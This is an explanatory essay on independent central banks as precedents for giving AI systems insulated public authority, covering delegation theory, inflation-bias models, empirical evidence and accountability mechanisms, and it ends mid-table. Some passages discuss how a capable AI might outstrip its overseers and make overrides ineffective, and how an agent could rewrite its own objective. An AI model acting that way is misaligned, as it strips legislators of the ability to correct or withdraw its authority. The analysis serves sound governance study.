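# Independent central banks and expert agencies as precedents for giving AI insulated authority

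## What is insulated authority, and why compare an AI system to a central bank?

An independent central bank is a public body that sets a country's interest rates without taking orders from elected politicians. Most rich democracies now have one, and many have similar bodies that police competition, supervise banks or regulate securities markets. Unelected specialists run these bodies and make decisions that bind everybody, and the law protects them, to varying degrees, from the politicians who gave them the job. The arrangement is fairly recent in its present form. The Bank of France became independent in 1993, and the Bank of England began setting interest rates independently only in 1997, according to GlobalCapital's *Autocrats are challenging central bank independence, perhaps rightly*.

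Some writers on artificial intelligence have recently looked to independent central banks and expert agencies as a possible precedent. If a democracy can give power to experts it cannot easily command, and remain a democracy, perhaps it could give some power to an AI system on similar terms. How far the precedent applies depends on how the human arrangement works, and a single interest-rate decision shows most of its parts.

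### One decision in November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee voted 8–1 to raise Bank Rate, its benchmark interest rate, by 0.25 percentage points to 4%, according to Xinhua's *Bank of England raises benchmark interest rate to 4 pct* (2026). The dissenter, Catherine L. Mann, wanted 4.25%. Inflation had reached 3.5% in September, against a target of 2%, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Raises Rate to 4% in 8-1 Vote* (2026). No minister had a vote, although such a rise makes borrowing more expensive for households, firms and the government itself.

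Political scientists describe such an arrangement as one between a principal and an agent. The principal holds a power and grants some of it to the agent, which then acts on the principal's behalf. This grant is called a delegation. Here the principal is Parliament, together with the Government that answers to it, and the agent is the Bank, acting through its committee. The delegation is set out in the Bank of England Act 1998, which gives the Bank "operational responsibility" for setting monetary policy to meet the Government's inflation target, in the words of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary, December 2025* (2025). The purpose and limits that the law sets for a delegated power are its mandate. Most of the Bank's mandate is a single number, the inflation target.

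An agent is insulated when the law protects it from its principal's day-to-day control. The chancellor, who runs the Treasury, was free to criticize the November rise but could not, in ordinary circumstances, have ordered the committee to reverse it.

The mandate did not settle the committee's decisions either, so whoever holds this power has to exercise judgement. Its nine members, all working to the same target, voted five to four to cut the rate to 3.75% in December 2025 and five to four to hold it there in February 2026, as the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary, February 2026* (2026) records.

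### Choosing the aim and choosing the means

*How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, a 1994 paper by the economists Debelle and Fischer, distinguishes two kinds of independence. A central bank has goal independence when it may set the final aims of monetary policy. It could decide, for instance, that stable prices matter less than stable output. It has instrument independence when it may choose how to pursue its aims. The paper's example of a bank with only instrument independence is the Reserve Bank of New Zealand. A contract with the government fixed its goals precisely, and the bank chose how to meet them. A bank ordered to make the money stock grow at a given rate would have neither kind of independence, apart from some technical choices about how to reach that rate.

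A speech from the Boston Fed, one of the regional banks in the US Federal Reserve System, makes the same point by separating the "what" from the "how". Congress sets the what, and the Federal Reserve (the Fed) needs freedom only over the how. Debelle and Fischer also concluded that a central bank should take its goals from someone else, and Debelle repeated this in the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, when he worked at that bank.

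In practice the line is blurry. Many mandates offer "only the most generic guidance on what to do", according to *Central Banks*, a study in legal and political theory, and a body with a vague mandate has to decide part of its aim itself. The Fed, for example, chose its own numerical inflation target. Paul Tucker, a former central banker whose book *Unelected Power* (2018) proposes principles for such delegations, complains in a Cato Institute article that the Fed discussed the choice with members of Congress behind the scenes when it should have consulted the public.

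Even with an exact inflation target, a central bank must choose how quickly to reach it. Debelle and Fischer cite the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, which knew by 1991 that inflation was rising. It could have prevented part of the inflation by raising short-term rates to something like 15%, but output would have fallen. It raised rates more gradually instead. Either course counts as a choice of means, but each burdens different people. Van 't Klooster, in *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy*, accepts that unelected experts make political choices and argues that a government may still delegate those choices, provided that doing so serves its own ultimate economic aims. So an AI system given only instrument independence would still decide how much unemployment to risk for a faster fall in inflation.

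### Advising and deciding

An adviser and an authority may employ the same experts and run the same models, but only the authority makes the final decision. When Debelle and Fischer described the Bank of England as "explicitly subservient to the Treasury", its officials could recommend an interest rate, and the chancellor could ignore them. Three years later, the Bank had the power to set the rate itself.

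Expertise is necessary to the case for an independent body, but it doesn't explain why the experts should make the decisions. In *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, a Regulatory Review essay about his book, Tucker points out that a government can have experts publish their advice and leave the decision with politicians. He argues that the reason to let experts decide is that politicians cannot credibly commit to a long-run aim while they compete for short-term popularity. Someone who wants an AI system to hold authority likewise needs a reason beyond the system being good at the task.

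Courts have already had to distinguish between software that advises and software that decides. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, to inform a sentence but not to determine it, and required warnings about the program's limitations. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) discusses the case and argues that this distinction holds only while the judge can still form an independent view. If nobody can assess an adviser's advice and everybody therefore follows it, the adviser has something close to authority, whatever its title.

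### The devices that insulate a body

Lawmakers have a small stock of devices for keeping politicians at a distance, and each closes off a different way of applying pressure.

Long fixed terms take appointments out of step with elections. The Fed's seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, as the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). One term expires every two years, so a president can expect to fill two seats on schedule in a four-year term, short of a majority. Early resignations can open seats sooner.

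A fixed term gives an official little protection if the president can end it at will, so it usually comes with for-cause removal, a rule that allows dismissal only for specified or serious reasons. The law gave both protections to the five commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law. They served seven-year terms, and the president could remove one only "for inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", which did not include voting against the president's wishes.

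Control of its own budget protects a body from a legislature that cannot dismiss its officials but could otherwise cut their funding. The Fed, for example, covers its costs from its own income, not from money voted by Congress. A ban on instructions guards against the most direct pressure, and the European Union's treaties forbid the European Central Bank to take orders from governments. Tucker adds control over the policy instrument itself. Even officials who could not be dismissed would not be making monetary policy if somebody else set the interest rate.

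Public bodies ranked by these devices range from the ministry, where an elected government makes the decisions itself, to the central bank. The table follows Tucker's classification of the American bodies and adds a ministry at the top.

| Kind of body | Example | May the executive dismiss its leaders over policy? | Does the legislature control its budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | UK Treasury | Yes | Yes |
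| Executive agency | US Environmental Protection Agency | Yes | Yes |
| Regulator insulated from one elected branch | US Securities and Exchange Commission | Traditionally no; in doubt since June 2026 | Yes |
| Central bank insulated from both | US Federal Reserve | No | No |

A ministry and an executive agency look alike in the table because they differ only in their tasks. The law gives the agency a defined job and its own head, but the president can dismiss that head at will.

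The doubt in the third row comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). President Trump had fired two FTC commissioners in 2025 without alleging any of the statutory causes, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Court held that the rule allowing commissioners to be removed only for cause violated the separation of powers. As part of its reasoning, the majority observed that an agency free of the president often becomes more subservient to Congress, which bears on what half-insulation achieves. The judgment concerned the FTC and left open whether the Fed should be treated differently, but its reasoning applies to any official who exercises the president's executive power. That middle tier was a large part of the American record of insulated expertise, so anyone who cites the record as a precedent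 now has to say which part they mean.

### The argument from precedent

Insulated AI authority is public decision-making power held by an AI system and shielded from day-to-day human control. An AI system would have this authority if, for example, Parliament kept the 2% target but gave the system the committee's nine votes, and the rate it chose took effect without a minister's or an official's signature. A government agency that licenses AI companies raises none of the same questions, because it is an ordinary human regulator with a new subject.

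An argument that such a grant could be acceptable runs as follows.

1. Democracies give binding public power to unelected experts, and deliberately make it hard for politicians to command them.
2. This power has stayed legitimate, because elected legislatures set its mandate and hold the experts to account.
3. It has also stayed revocable, because those legislatures can take it back.
4. So a people can put some decisions beyond its day-to-day control without losing the power to govern itself.
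5. An AI system could receive authority under a similar mandate and similar controls.
6. So giving an AI insulated authority need not disempower the people who give it, where disempowerment means losing the ability to steer or correct the decisions that govern them.

The conclusion is a weak one. It says "need not", and one workable design would be enough to make it true.

Several writers have supplied parts of this argument, though for different ends. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, compares AI systems with expert administrative agencies, since both know more than their overseers and may drift from their purpose, and looks to administrative law for rules on when to delegate. Caputo is hopeful but cautious. In one example, an AI works out the threshold at which a developer must run a full risk evaluation, but an accountable human may still have to accept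 or reject the result, which would leave the AI as an adviser. Rost tests whether an AI far more capable than any human institution could meet the standards that people apply to central banks, and finds that the analogy fails. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) contrasts the legitimacy of human institutions with that of AI systems, which is always delegated and must be rebuilt by people outside the system when it fails. Neither Caputo nor Rost defends the whole argument.

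Each premise of the argument needs its own evidence. One is that insulation has been beneficial, not merely harmless. Another is that existing insulated bodies are legitimate. Critics say these bodies have a democratic deficit, meaning that citizens and their representatives have too little influence or control over how they use their power. If the critics are right, an AI with the powers of a central bank would have the same fault, and the comparison would be a reason against giving it such authority.

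The fifth step matters most to the argument and has the least historical support. The controls on central bankers work on human beings. Tucker thinks that insulated officials stick to their mandate largely because they want the esteem of the public and their peers. Dismissal is a threat to someone who would mind losing the post. It is not obvious what esteem or dismissal would mean for an AI system. Another problem is the capability gap, the difference between what an agent and its overseers can understand and do. Legislators with a few staff economists can tell whether a central bank is hitting its target and can question its governor about the reasons. Rost objects that a sufficiently capable AI would reverse this relationship, because it would understand its principal far better than the principal understood it.

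### Two senses of "revocable"

The claim that delegated power has stayed revocable can mean two things. Formal revocability is the legal right to withdraw the power. Parliament has this right, since a majority can amend or repeal the 1998 Act, and Tucker even says that an independent monetary authority "exists at the assembly's pleasure". Effective revocability is the practical ability to withdraw the power and manage without the agent without unacceptable harm. The same distinction applies to an override, in which a principal replaces one decision but leaves the agent in place. The legal right to set a different interest rate is of little use to a principal who doesn't know what the rate should be.

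For the Bank of England, the two senses roughly coincide. If Parliament returned control of interest rates to the Treasury, the chancellor would resume a job that chancellors did until 1997, and could use the same published statistics as the Bank and hire many of the same economists. Markets tend to panic when politicians try to take control of monetary policy, as GlobalCapital notes, but governments could withstand that.

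Now suppose an AI system has set the interest rate for twenty years under an unchanged statute. The committee is gone, its staff have moved to other work, and nobody at the Treasury can forecast inflation nearly as well as the system does. Parliament could still repeal the statute quickly, but it would then have to guess at the right rate or switch the system back on. Rost makes the general point that the formal existence of an override is not enough if the practical capacity to use it is missing.

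Insulation is meant to make interference difficult, so the difficulty of withdrawing authority does not by itself show that something has gone wrong. A delegation that any minister could cancel after a brief setback would not be a real commitment. But the source of the difficulty matters. A government can choose to withdraw authority despite angry markets and a hostile press, but if it has lost the skills to do the work itself, it cannot restore them simply by deciding to.

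## Why do elected governments give up control of policy on purpose, and does it work?

Very few countries had a truly independent central bank in 1985, as Rogoff recalls in *Risks to Central-Bank Independence* (2021). By the time the Bank of England Act passed in 1998, what *The fallacies of central bank independence* (Forder, 2022) calls an "extraordinarily rapid global revolution" was practically over. Each participating government gave up a power it could have used to please voters. Most economists explain this by time inconsistency, the problem that the best policy to promise is no longer the best to carry out once others have relied on the promise.

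*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates the problem with a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses there, and the government announces that it will never pay for flood defences. If people believed the announcement, they would not build. But once houses are there, the best policy is to protect them, and everybody can foresee this. So people build houses, and army engineers then build dams and levees to protect them.

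Taxes on savings raise the same problem. A government that wants people to save should promise to tax capital lightly. But once people have saved, a tax can't change how much they saved, so the government would do better to tax those savings heavily and cut taxes on work. *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences when the two economists won the Nobel prize, gives an example in which the tax on capital income rises to 100% and people, expecting this, save nothing.

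Kydland and Prescott assume that policymakers want what the public wants and know exactly what their actions will do, so better intentions or forecasts would not solve the problem. It arises because people act on their expectations of future policy, and a policymaker who makes a new decision each time treats those earlier actions as fixed.

### The inflation bias, worked through

Kydland and Prescott's main example was inflation. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, developed it into a theory of why inflation in countries like the United States had been too high. A simplified version needs only two equations. One gives society's loss, which a good policymaker tries to make as small as possible:

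Loss = π² + λ(y − k)²

Here π is inflation in per cent, and zero is taken to be ideal. Output, y, is measured as a percentage above or below its normal level, and k is the output that society would like. The number λ is the weight that society puts on output relative to inflation. The other equation says what determines output:

y = π − πᵉ + ε

The term πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed their wages, and ε is a shock, such as a jump in oil prices, that averages zero over time. The shock arrives after workers and firms have agreed wages but before the policymaker acts. Inflation above πᵉ raises output because wages are already fixed, so higher prices make labour cheaper in real terms and firms hire more workers.

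The theory holds only if k is above zero, meaning that normal output is lower than society would like. Barro and Gordon argue that it is lower because taxes and unemployment benefits keep employment below its efficient level.

Take k = 4 and λ = 0.5, and leave out the shock for now. Suppose the government promises zero inflation and everybody believes it. If it keeps the promise, output stays at its normal level and the loss is 0.5 × 4² = 8. If it creates inflation of 1.33% instead, output rises by 1.33% and the loss falls to about 5.3. Once wages are fixed, breaking the promise is better for everyone. But workers can do the same calculation, so they would not have believed the promise.

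To find what they will believe, treat πᵉ as fixed and choose the π that makes the loss smallest. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

π = λ(k − y).

People who understand the policymaker's position are not wrong on average, so surprises average zero, and so does y. Taking averages of both sides then gives

πᵉ = λk.

With these numbers, expected inflation is 0.5 × 4, or 2%. At that rate, the harm from a little more inflation equals the benefit from a little more output, so the policymaker has no reason to push inflation above what people expect. Output is no higher than it would be at zero inflation, but the loss is 12 instead of 8. Economists call the extra inflation the inflation bias.

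An AI system that forecast perfectly, shared society's preferences exactly and chose the best interest rate every month would still produce 2% inflation in this model. To avoid this, it would need some way to bind itself, or preferences different from the public's.

### A banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does

A fixed rule is one way to bind a policymaker. Debelle and Fischer point out that a complete rule would need only "a technical institute" to carry it out, not an independent central bank. But nobody knows how to write a rule that covers every event. The economist Milton Friedman wanted the US constitution to fix the growth of the money supply. Rogoff thinks this would have been a mistake, because payment systems later changed in ways Friedman did not foresee, which made the demand for money very unstable.

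Rogoff's own proposal, in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985), was to keep discretion but give it to a central banker who puts more weight on inflation than society does. He showed that society can gain from such an appointment. Suppose the public's λ is still 0.5 but the banker's is 0.1. Since everyone knows the banker has little interest in boosting output, expected inflation falls to 0.1 × 4, or 0.4%.

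The price appears when a shock hits. Putting πᵉ = λk back into the equations gives

π = λk − λε/(1 + λ) and y = ε/(1 + λ).

A shock of ε = −3 would cut output by 3% if nobody responded. A policymaker with λ = 0.5 lets inflation rise by one percentage point, which limits the fall in output to 2%. The banker with λ = 0.1 lets inflation rise by about 0.27 points, and output falls by 2.73%. A banker who cared only about inflation would let output fall by 3%.

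The appointment helps only if the shocks are usually small enough. By the public's own λ of 0.5, the banker with λ = 0.1 does better than the government as long as the standard deviation of the shocks is below 6.6. Above that, the harm from deeper recessions outweighs the benefit of lower inflation. Rogoff proved that, in general, the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

### Contracts and overrides

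*Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability* (Walsh, 1995) describes a way to avoid this trade-off. The government appoints a banker who shares society's preferences and imposes a penalty on the banker in proportion to inflation. In the example, the penalty must be 2λk, or 4 units of loss for each percentage point of inflation. This exactly offsets the temptation to create surprise inflation, because that temptation is the same size whatever the shock. The banker then has no average inflation bias and still responds to shocks as the public would wish.

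| Who sets policy | Expected inflation | Inflation after a shock of −3 | Output after a shock of −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, λ = 0.5 | 2% | 3% | −2% |
| Conservative banker, λ = 0.1 | 0.4% | 0.67% | −2.73% |
| Banker who cares only about inflation, λ = 0 | 0% | 0% | −3% |
| Banker with λ = 0.5 under Walsh's contract | 0% | 1% | −2% |

The contract need not involve money, since Walsh shows that a rule dismissing the governor when inflation passes a critical level can have the same effect. New Zealand came closest to this design. Its 1989 law made price stability the sole aim of monetary policy, and the governor and the finance minister agreed on a public target of 0–2% inflation. The agreement listed the events that would excuse a miss, including a natural disaster, a change in indirect taxes and a livestock disease. A governor who missed the target without such an excuse could be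 dismissed.

Simple contracts of this kind work only if the banker shares society's preferences. Otherwise the penalty has to depend on more than inflation and is much harder to write. Walsh also asks what happens if central bankers choose their own performance measure. By Rogoff's logic, a banker who dislikes inflation would gain by handing policy to somebody who dislikes it even more, and that person would gain by doing the same. The process ends with a measure that gives no weight to unemployment, however much the public cares about it. This is a strong argument for having the government set the goal, and it would apply to any agent, human or artificial, that could rewrite its own objective.

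In Lohmann's 1992 model, which Debelle and Fischer summarize, the government can overrule Rogoff's conservative banker, but it incurs a loss by doing so. Suppose that loss is 3 units and people expect 0.4% inflation. In a quiet year the government would gain only about 1.7 units by taking over, less than it would lose, so it leaves the banker alone. After a shock of −3 it would gain about 4.8. The banker foresees this and raises inflation to about 1.05%, just enough to make overruling not worthwhile, which limits the fall in output to about 2.35%. (These figures make the arrangement look slightly better than it is, since people would foresee the concession and expect a little more inflation.) In equilibrium the government never overrules the banker, but the threat makes the banker respond more strongly to large shocks.

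An unused override may still constrain the central banker, provided the government can judge the banker's decisions well enough to make the threat credible.

### Does delegation only move the problem?

If people cannot trust a government's promise about inflation, it is not clear why they should trust its promise to leave the central bank alone. Bennett McCallum made this objection in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), writing that contracts with central banks "merely relocate" the incentive to break promises. In the worked example, once workers have settled for wages that assume 0.4% inflation, the government could replace the conservative banker, create inflation of about 1.5% and reduce society's loss from 8.2 to 6.5.

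Bilbiie (2006), in *Deus ex machina*, proves a stronger version of the objection. A government that cannot commit itself will choose a contract that reproduces the old inflation instead of the ideal one, because its incentives favour that inflation. Making the contract harder to revise only postpones the problem, unless the government is infinitely averse to revising it.

Defenders of delegation reply that a law is harder to change than an interest rate. Walsh notes that a government may need a supermajority to amend a central bank's statute, and that having to announce a change publicly can itself be a significant deterrent. Referees of Rogoff's 1985 paper told him that independence was a "superficial veil" that a government could strip away whenever convenient. He thought that frictions and barriers might be enough to make independence real, and most economists came to agree.

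The delay also matters because, in the model, inflation raises output only when it takes people by surprise. If repealing the central bank's independence takes a year of public debate, workers can ask for higher wages before the inflation comes, and the government gets the inflation without the extra output. Kydland and Prescott suggested laws that impose a lag between a policy decision and its effect. Such a lag removes the gain from breaking the promise, whereas a fine smaller than the gain would not stop the government from breaking it.

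This reply seems right to me about repeal, which is slow and public, but a government can still pressure the governor in a private phone call.

Insulating an AI system in law would not commit the government to anything if officials could change the system's objective without announcing it. People setting wages would have reason to rely on the commitment only if changing the objective were a slow and visible process, like amending a statute.

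### Other reasons to delegate

Some economists doubt that the temptation exists. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the Fed, argued in 1997 that policymakers do not try to push output above its normal level. If so, k in the notation above is zero, and so is the inflation bias. Even if the temptation exists, McCallum argued in 1995, nothing forces a central bank to give in to it every year. Reputation might also restrain the bank. In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983), a policymaker who deals repeatedly with the same public achieves a result between the ideal rule and full discretion, and closer to discretion the less the policymaker cares about the future.

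Impatience also underlies a simpler case for independence, which McCallum (2010) sets out in *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy*. When a central bank cuts interest rates, output and employment start to rise within two or three months, but inflation follows only after a year or two. A politician facing an election in six months will therefore see the benefits before the vote and the inflation after it. The argument relies only on this difference in timing, which McCallum finds economists of nearly every school accept, and doesn't assume that the government tries to fool wage-setters. It supports giving the decision to somebody with a long time horizon.

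Tucker (2020), in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*, makes a constitutional argument for central bank independence. Surprise inflation reduces the real value of government debt, so it works like a tax. A president or prime minister who controlled the printing of money could raise revenue without asking the legislature, which would undo one of the oldest limits on executive power. On this view, the elected executive is the last body that should control money, so the legislature has a reason to take monetary policy away from ministers. The argument applies to few other kinds of policy.

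Expertise explains why governments consult specialists, but Tucker's earlier argument showed that it doesn't explain why specialists should have the final word. A less flattering explanation is that ministers want somebody else to take the blame. High interest rates are unpopular, and a minister who cannot set them can sympathize with borrowers. Governments may also want to bind their successors. A party that expects to lose the next election has good reason to stop its rivals from controlling interest rates, even if it would have preferred to keep control itself. These motives can lead governments to create an independent body whether or not independence improves policy.

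Central bank independence may have spread so quickly largely because governments imitated one another. Kathleen McNamara argued in *Rational Fictions* (2002) that governments adopted independent central banks largely because the institution had come to look modern and legitimate, and less because they had evidence that it worked. Good Authority's *Can central banks and sound money survive a collapse* (2025), by the political scientists Cristina Bodea and Raymond Hicks, reports that Venezuela, Russia and Belarus all increased their central banks' legal independence, and that international financial institutions had long promoted such independence as best practice. It seems unlikely that all three governments meant to give up control of policy, so their reforms fit McNamara's argument quite well.

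These explanations are compatible, and governments probably had different mixtures of motives. But the explanations support different conclusions about AI. If governments delegated to solve a commitment problem, the precedent applies only to tasks with that problem. If they delegated to avoid blame or to match their neighbours, the number of independent central banks is poor evidence that delegation is wise, and an AI system would be just as convenient to blame.

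### Does independence lower inflation?

Researchers usually test the theory by scoring central bank laws and comparing the scores with inflation. Walsh's survey *Central bank independence* (2005) describes the best-known index, by Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, which covers four features. A bank scores higher if its head has a long term and protection from dismissal, if it makes policy without the government, if price stability is its main or only goal, and if the law limits how much it can lend to the government. In the 1980s Switzerland scored highest, closely followed by Germany, and Poland and Yugoslavia scored lowest.

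Early studies of rich countries found lower inflation where central banks were more independent. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared sixteen of these countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent. Growth and its variability showed no relation to independence. Estimates from the high-inflation 1970s, reported in Walsh's survey, imply that moving from the Bank of England's level of independence at the time to the Bundesbank's would be associated with average inflation four percentage points lower.

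Economists called this a free lunch. Rogoff's model predicts that a conservative central banker will lower inflation but make output more variable, and the data didn't show that added variability. Debelle and Fischer suspected that countries with independent central banks also had better-staffed central banks and more disciplined governments, which caused fewer shocks of their own.

Debelle and Fischer found that, across the industrial countries, output losses in recessions were larger where the central bank was more independent. They also calculated how much output, as a percentage of annual GDP, a country lost for each percentage point by which it reduced inflation. In the early 1980s the figure was 3.56 for Germany and 1.83 for the United States, although the Bundesbank was more independent and was supposed to have greater credibility. If independence made promises of low inflation believable,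 workers should have accepted smaller pay rises as soon as the bank announced a tighter policy, and the recessions should have been milder. Debelle and Fischer concluded that independent banks "have to prove their toughness repeatedly, by being tough".

This is a serious problem for the theory, because it suggests that independence may lower inflation through a different mechanism from the one in the theory. A bank that is willing to cause recessions will bring inflation down even if nobody believes its promises.

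It is also unclear whether central bank independence causes low inflation. Adam Posen argued in 1993 that both result from a strong constituency that opposes inflation, and that changing the law without one would achieve nothing. Germany, with its memory of hyperinflation, is the most likely example. Campillo and Miron (1997) found that independence did little to explain inflation once they controlled for other relevant differences between countries. The index of independence also counts a law that puts price stability first as a sign of independence, so part of the correlation may show only that countries which say they want low inflation tend to have it.

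The correlation also disappeared in the early studies once they included poorer countries. Among those countries, inflation was higher where governments replaced their central bank governors more often, whatever the law said about the governors' terms. Walsh's survey notes that even this link is ambiguous, because a government may dismiss a governor for failing to control inflation.

Bodea and Hicks report that legal independence has its clearest effect on inflation where the rule of law is strong, which could explain the difference between rich and poor countries. In countries with strong rule of law, a government that wants to change the central bank's statute has to argue its case in the legislature, the press and perhaps the courts. This makes repeal slow and visible, as the reply to McCallum requires. Where a president can ignore the statute, as happened in Turkey, a high score on the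 index gives the public little reason to expect low inflation.

Newer datasets cover far more countries and track changes in the law year by year. Ana Carolina Garriga's *Central Bank Independence in the World* (2016) covers 182 countries from 1970 to 2012, and Davide Romelli's *The Political Economy of Reforms in Central Bank Design* (2022) covers 154 from 1972 to 2017. Researchers can use them to compare a country with itself before and after a reform, which removes some of the fixed national differences that complicated the early work. *More Effective than We Thought* (Garriga and Rodriguez, 2020) used such data and found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in 118 developing countries, with a larger effect in the more democratic ones. This makes the early negative result for poorer countries look less secure. The newer data do not fully answer Posen's objection,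 because a country may reform its central bank just when its public loses patience with inflation.

Rogoff relies mostly on timing. As recently as 1992, 45 countries had inflation above 40%. He accepts that cheap Chinese imports and computers helped to bring inflation down, but thinks the dates at which different countries succeeded leave "little question" that central bank independence mattered most. The statistical evidence doesn't justify that much confidence. It supports the narrower claim that independence has gone with lower inflation in countries where governments obey their own laws, with no visible harm to long-run growth, but how much of the fall in inflation was caused by independence is still unsettled.

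### The inflation of 2021–23

After two decades of low inflation, prices rose sharply in countries whose central banks were fully independent. Annual inflation peaked at 9.1% in the United States in June 2022, and at 10.6% in the euro area and 11.1% in the United Kingdom that October. All three central banks had a 2% target.

The episode shows that independence does not guarantee low inflation, which is consistent with the theory. In the model, even a conservative banker lets inflation rise somewhat after a bad shock, and the pandemic and the war in Ukraine caused several. Independence is supposed to remove the bias that raises average inflation. Still, many critics thought that the central banks had misread the inflation as temporary and raised rates too late. If so, the banks made an error of judgement, which insulation does nothing to prevent. Insulation may even prolong such errors if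 officials who share the same models face little outside pressure to reconsider.

Later events were more favourable to independence. The banks raised interest rates steeply, which elected politicians might have been reluctant to do, and by December 2023 inflation was down to 3.4% in the United States, 2.9% in the euro area and 4.0% in the United Kingdom. American unemployment stayed below 4% for nearly the whole period, so inflation fell with much less economic damage than in the recessions that Debelle and Fischer studied. People may have continued to expect low inflation because they trusted the central banks. But energy prices fell and supply chains recovered at the same time, which would have lowered inflation under any institution.

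The episode is also a poor test because nearly every rich democracy had an independent central bank by 2021, which left no comparable group of countries without one.

### Regulators outside money

Time inconsistency arises wherever people must commit money before a government decides how to treat them. An electricity company, for example, cannot move a power station once it is built. Before construction, a government should promise prices high enough to repay the investment. Once the station is running, the government can please voters by forcing prices down, and the company will keep producing as long as prices cover fuel and wages. Investors who foresee this will not build, just as savers who foresee a 100% tax will not save. One possible solution is to have an independent regulator set prices.

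The evidence on such regulators is thinner than the evidence on central banks, but some of it supports the same conclusion. *The Impact of Regulatory Governance and Privatization on Electricity Industry Generation Capacity in Developing Economies* (Cubbin and Stern, 2006) covers 28 developing countries from 1980 to 2001 and finds that those with a regulatory law and a better-designed regulator had more generating capacity per person. Its measure of good design combined autonomy with other features, such as funding from licence fees, so the result does not isolate the effect of independence.

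A government that owns the dominant telephone company gains when rivals have to pay a lot to connect to the company's network. In *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, Edwards and Waverman (2006) found that state ownership was associated with higher connection charges in the European Union, but less so where the regulator was more independent of the government.

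Generating capacity and connection charges are easy to count, but many other agencies have no agreed measure of success. A competition authority that blocks a merger never learns what the merged company would have charged, and a bank supervisor gets little credit for a crisis that did not happen. Tucker argues that insulation makes sense only where outsiders can monitor the objective, since committing to something vague is "hardly commitment at all". Central banks meet this condition unusually well, because a statistics office publishes the inflation rate every month. A government that gave an AI system authority over visas or prison sentences would have no comparable figure to check whether the system was keeping to its mandate.

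## How are insulated bodies held to account?

Anyone can compare the monthly inflation figure with a central bank's target, but missing the target does not by itself oblige anyone to explain why. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist, whether or not it delegated the power.

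This definition is narrower than everyday usage. A body that publishes everything is transparent, but it is accountable only if a particular forum examines what it publishes. Consulting the public before a decision does not count as accountability, which concerns conduct that has already happened. Bovens also requires that officials could face consequences, because otherwise they are only volunteering information. The consequences can be informal, such as having to defend oneself in front of television cameras, and the forum need not impose them itself. Many ombudsmen, for example, can only report what they find and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

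### One interest-rate decision

The Bank of England's decision to raise its rate to 4% in November 2026 shows what central bankers have to disclose, and to whom.

The 1998 Act requires the Treasury to define price stability at least once a year (HM Treasury, *HMT monetary policy remit*). The chancellor reconfirmed the 2% target in late October, about a week before the decision (Financial News, *Healey confirms 2% inflation target for MPC with CPI at 3.1%*, 2026). The Bank told Parliament that setting the remit annually is atypical. It said that many central banks set their own targets or agree them with the government, and that reviews elsewhere come perhaps every five years (Financial News, *Bank of England tells MPs annual remit setting is atypical*, 2026). The annual exercise gives British ministers a regular, public occasion to change the target if they dislike it.

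The Bank of England publishes each Monetary Policy Committee member's vote with the decision. Since November 2025 it has also published each member's reasons, as Central Banking's *Bailey switches sides as BoE holds at 4% in 5–4 decision* reported at the time.

These statements make specific questions possible. In July 2026 the governor, Andrew Bailey, voted with a 6–3 majority to hold the rate at 3.75%. He wrote in the minutes that there was little evidence yet of second-round effects, which are rises in wages and other prices that follow a rise in energy prices (Bank of England, *Bank Rate maintained at 3.75%*, 2026). In November the Bank still saw little evidence of them, but Bailey now backed an increase. The Bank of England's *Interest rates and Bank Rate* (2026) gives two main reasons: energy had been expensive for so long that the Bank now expected knock-on effects, and the economy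 had been stronger than the Bank had forecast. It also predicts inflation of about 5% by mid-2027. An MP can ask Bailey why three more months of expensive energy outweighed the lack of evidence, and can check in 2027 whether the prediction was right.

When inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the governor must also write an open letter to the chancellor. The letter must explain why inflation missed the target, how the committee is responding, how long it thinks the return to 2% should take, and what trade-off it has made between inflation and output. If inflation is still more than one point off target after three months, the governor must write again, according to HM Treasury's *HMT open letters*. In 1998 the economist Charlie Bean estimated that inflation would miss the target by that much perhaps 40% to 60% of the time. But the first letter took ten years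 to arrive, according to Financial News.

These letters have been more common lately, and the one of 30 April 2026 shows how much the duty demands in practice. Inflation had reached 3.3% in March. Bailey (2026) mainly blamed the conflict in the Middle East, which had pushed petrol from 130 to around 157 pence a litre, but also pointed to services inflation of 4.5%. He gave forecasts for the next two quarters and reported that the committee had held the rate at 3.75%. He wrote that inflation would return to 2% "in the medium term", without giving a date, and did not estimate how much output the country might lose on the way. The chancellor replied the same day, thanking him and acknowledging the forecast (HM Treasury, 2026).

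Such an exchange carries no penalty, but it commits the Bank to an explanation. Bailey copied his letter to the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee, who can test that explanation at a hearing.

The Fed and the European Central Bank (ECB) have comparable duties, with some differences.

| | Bank of England | Federal Reserve | European Central Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
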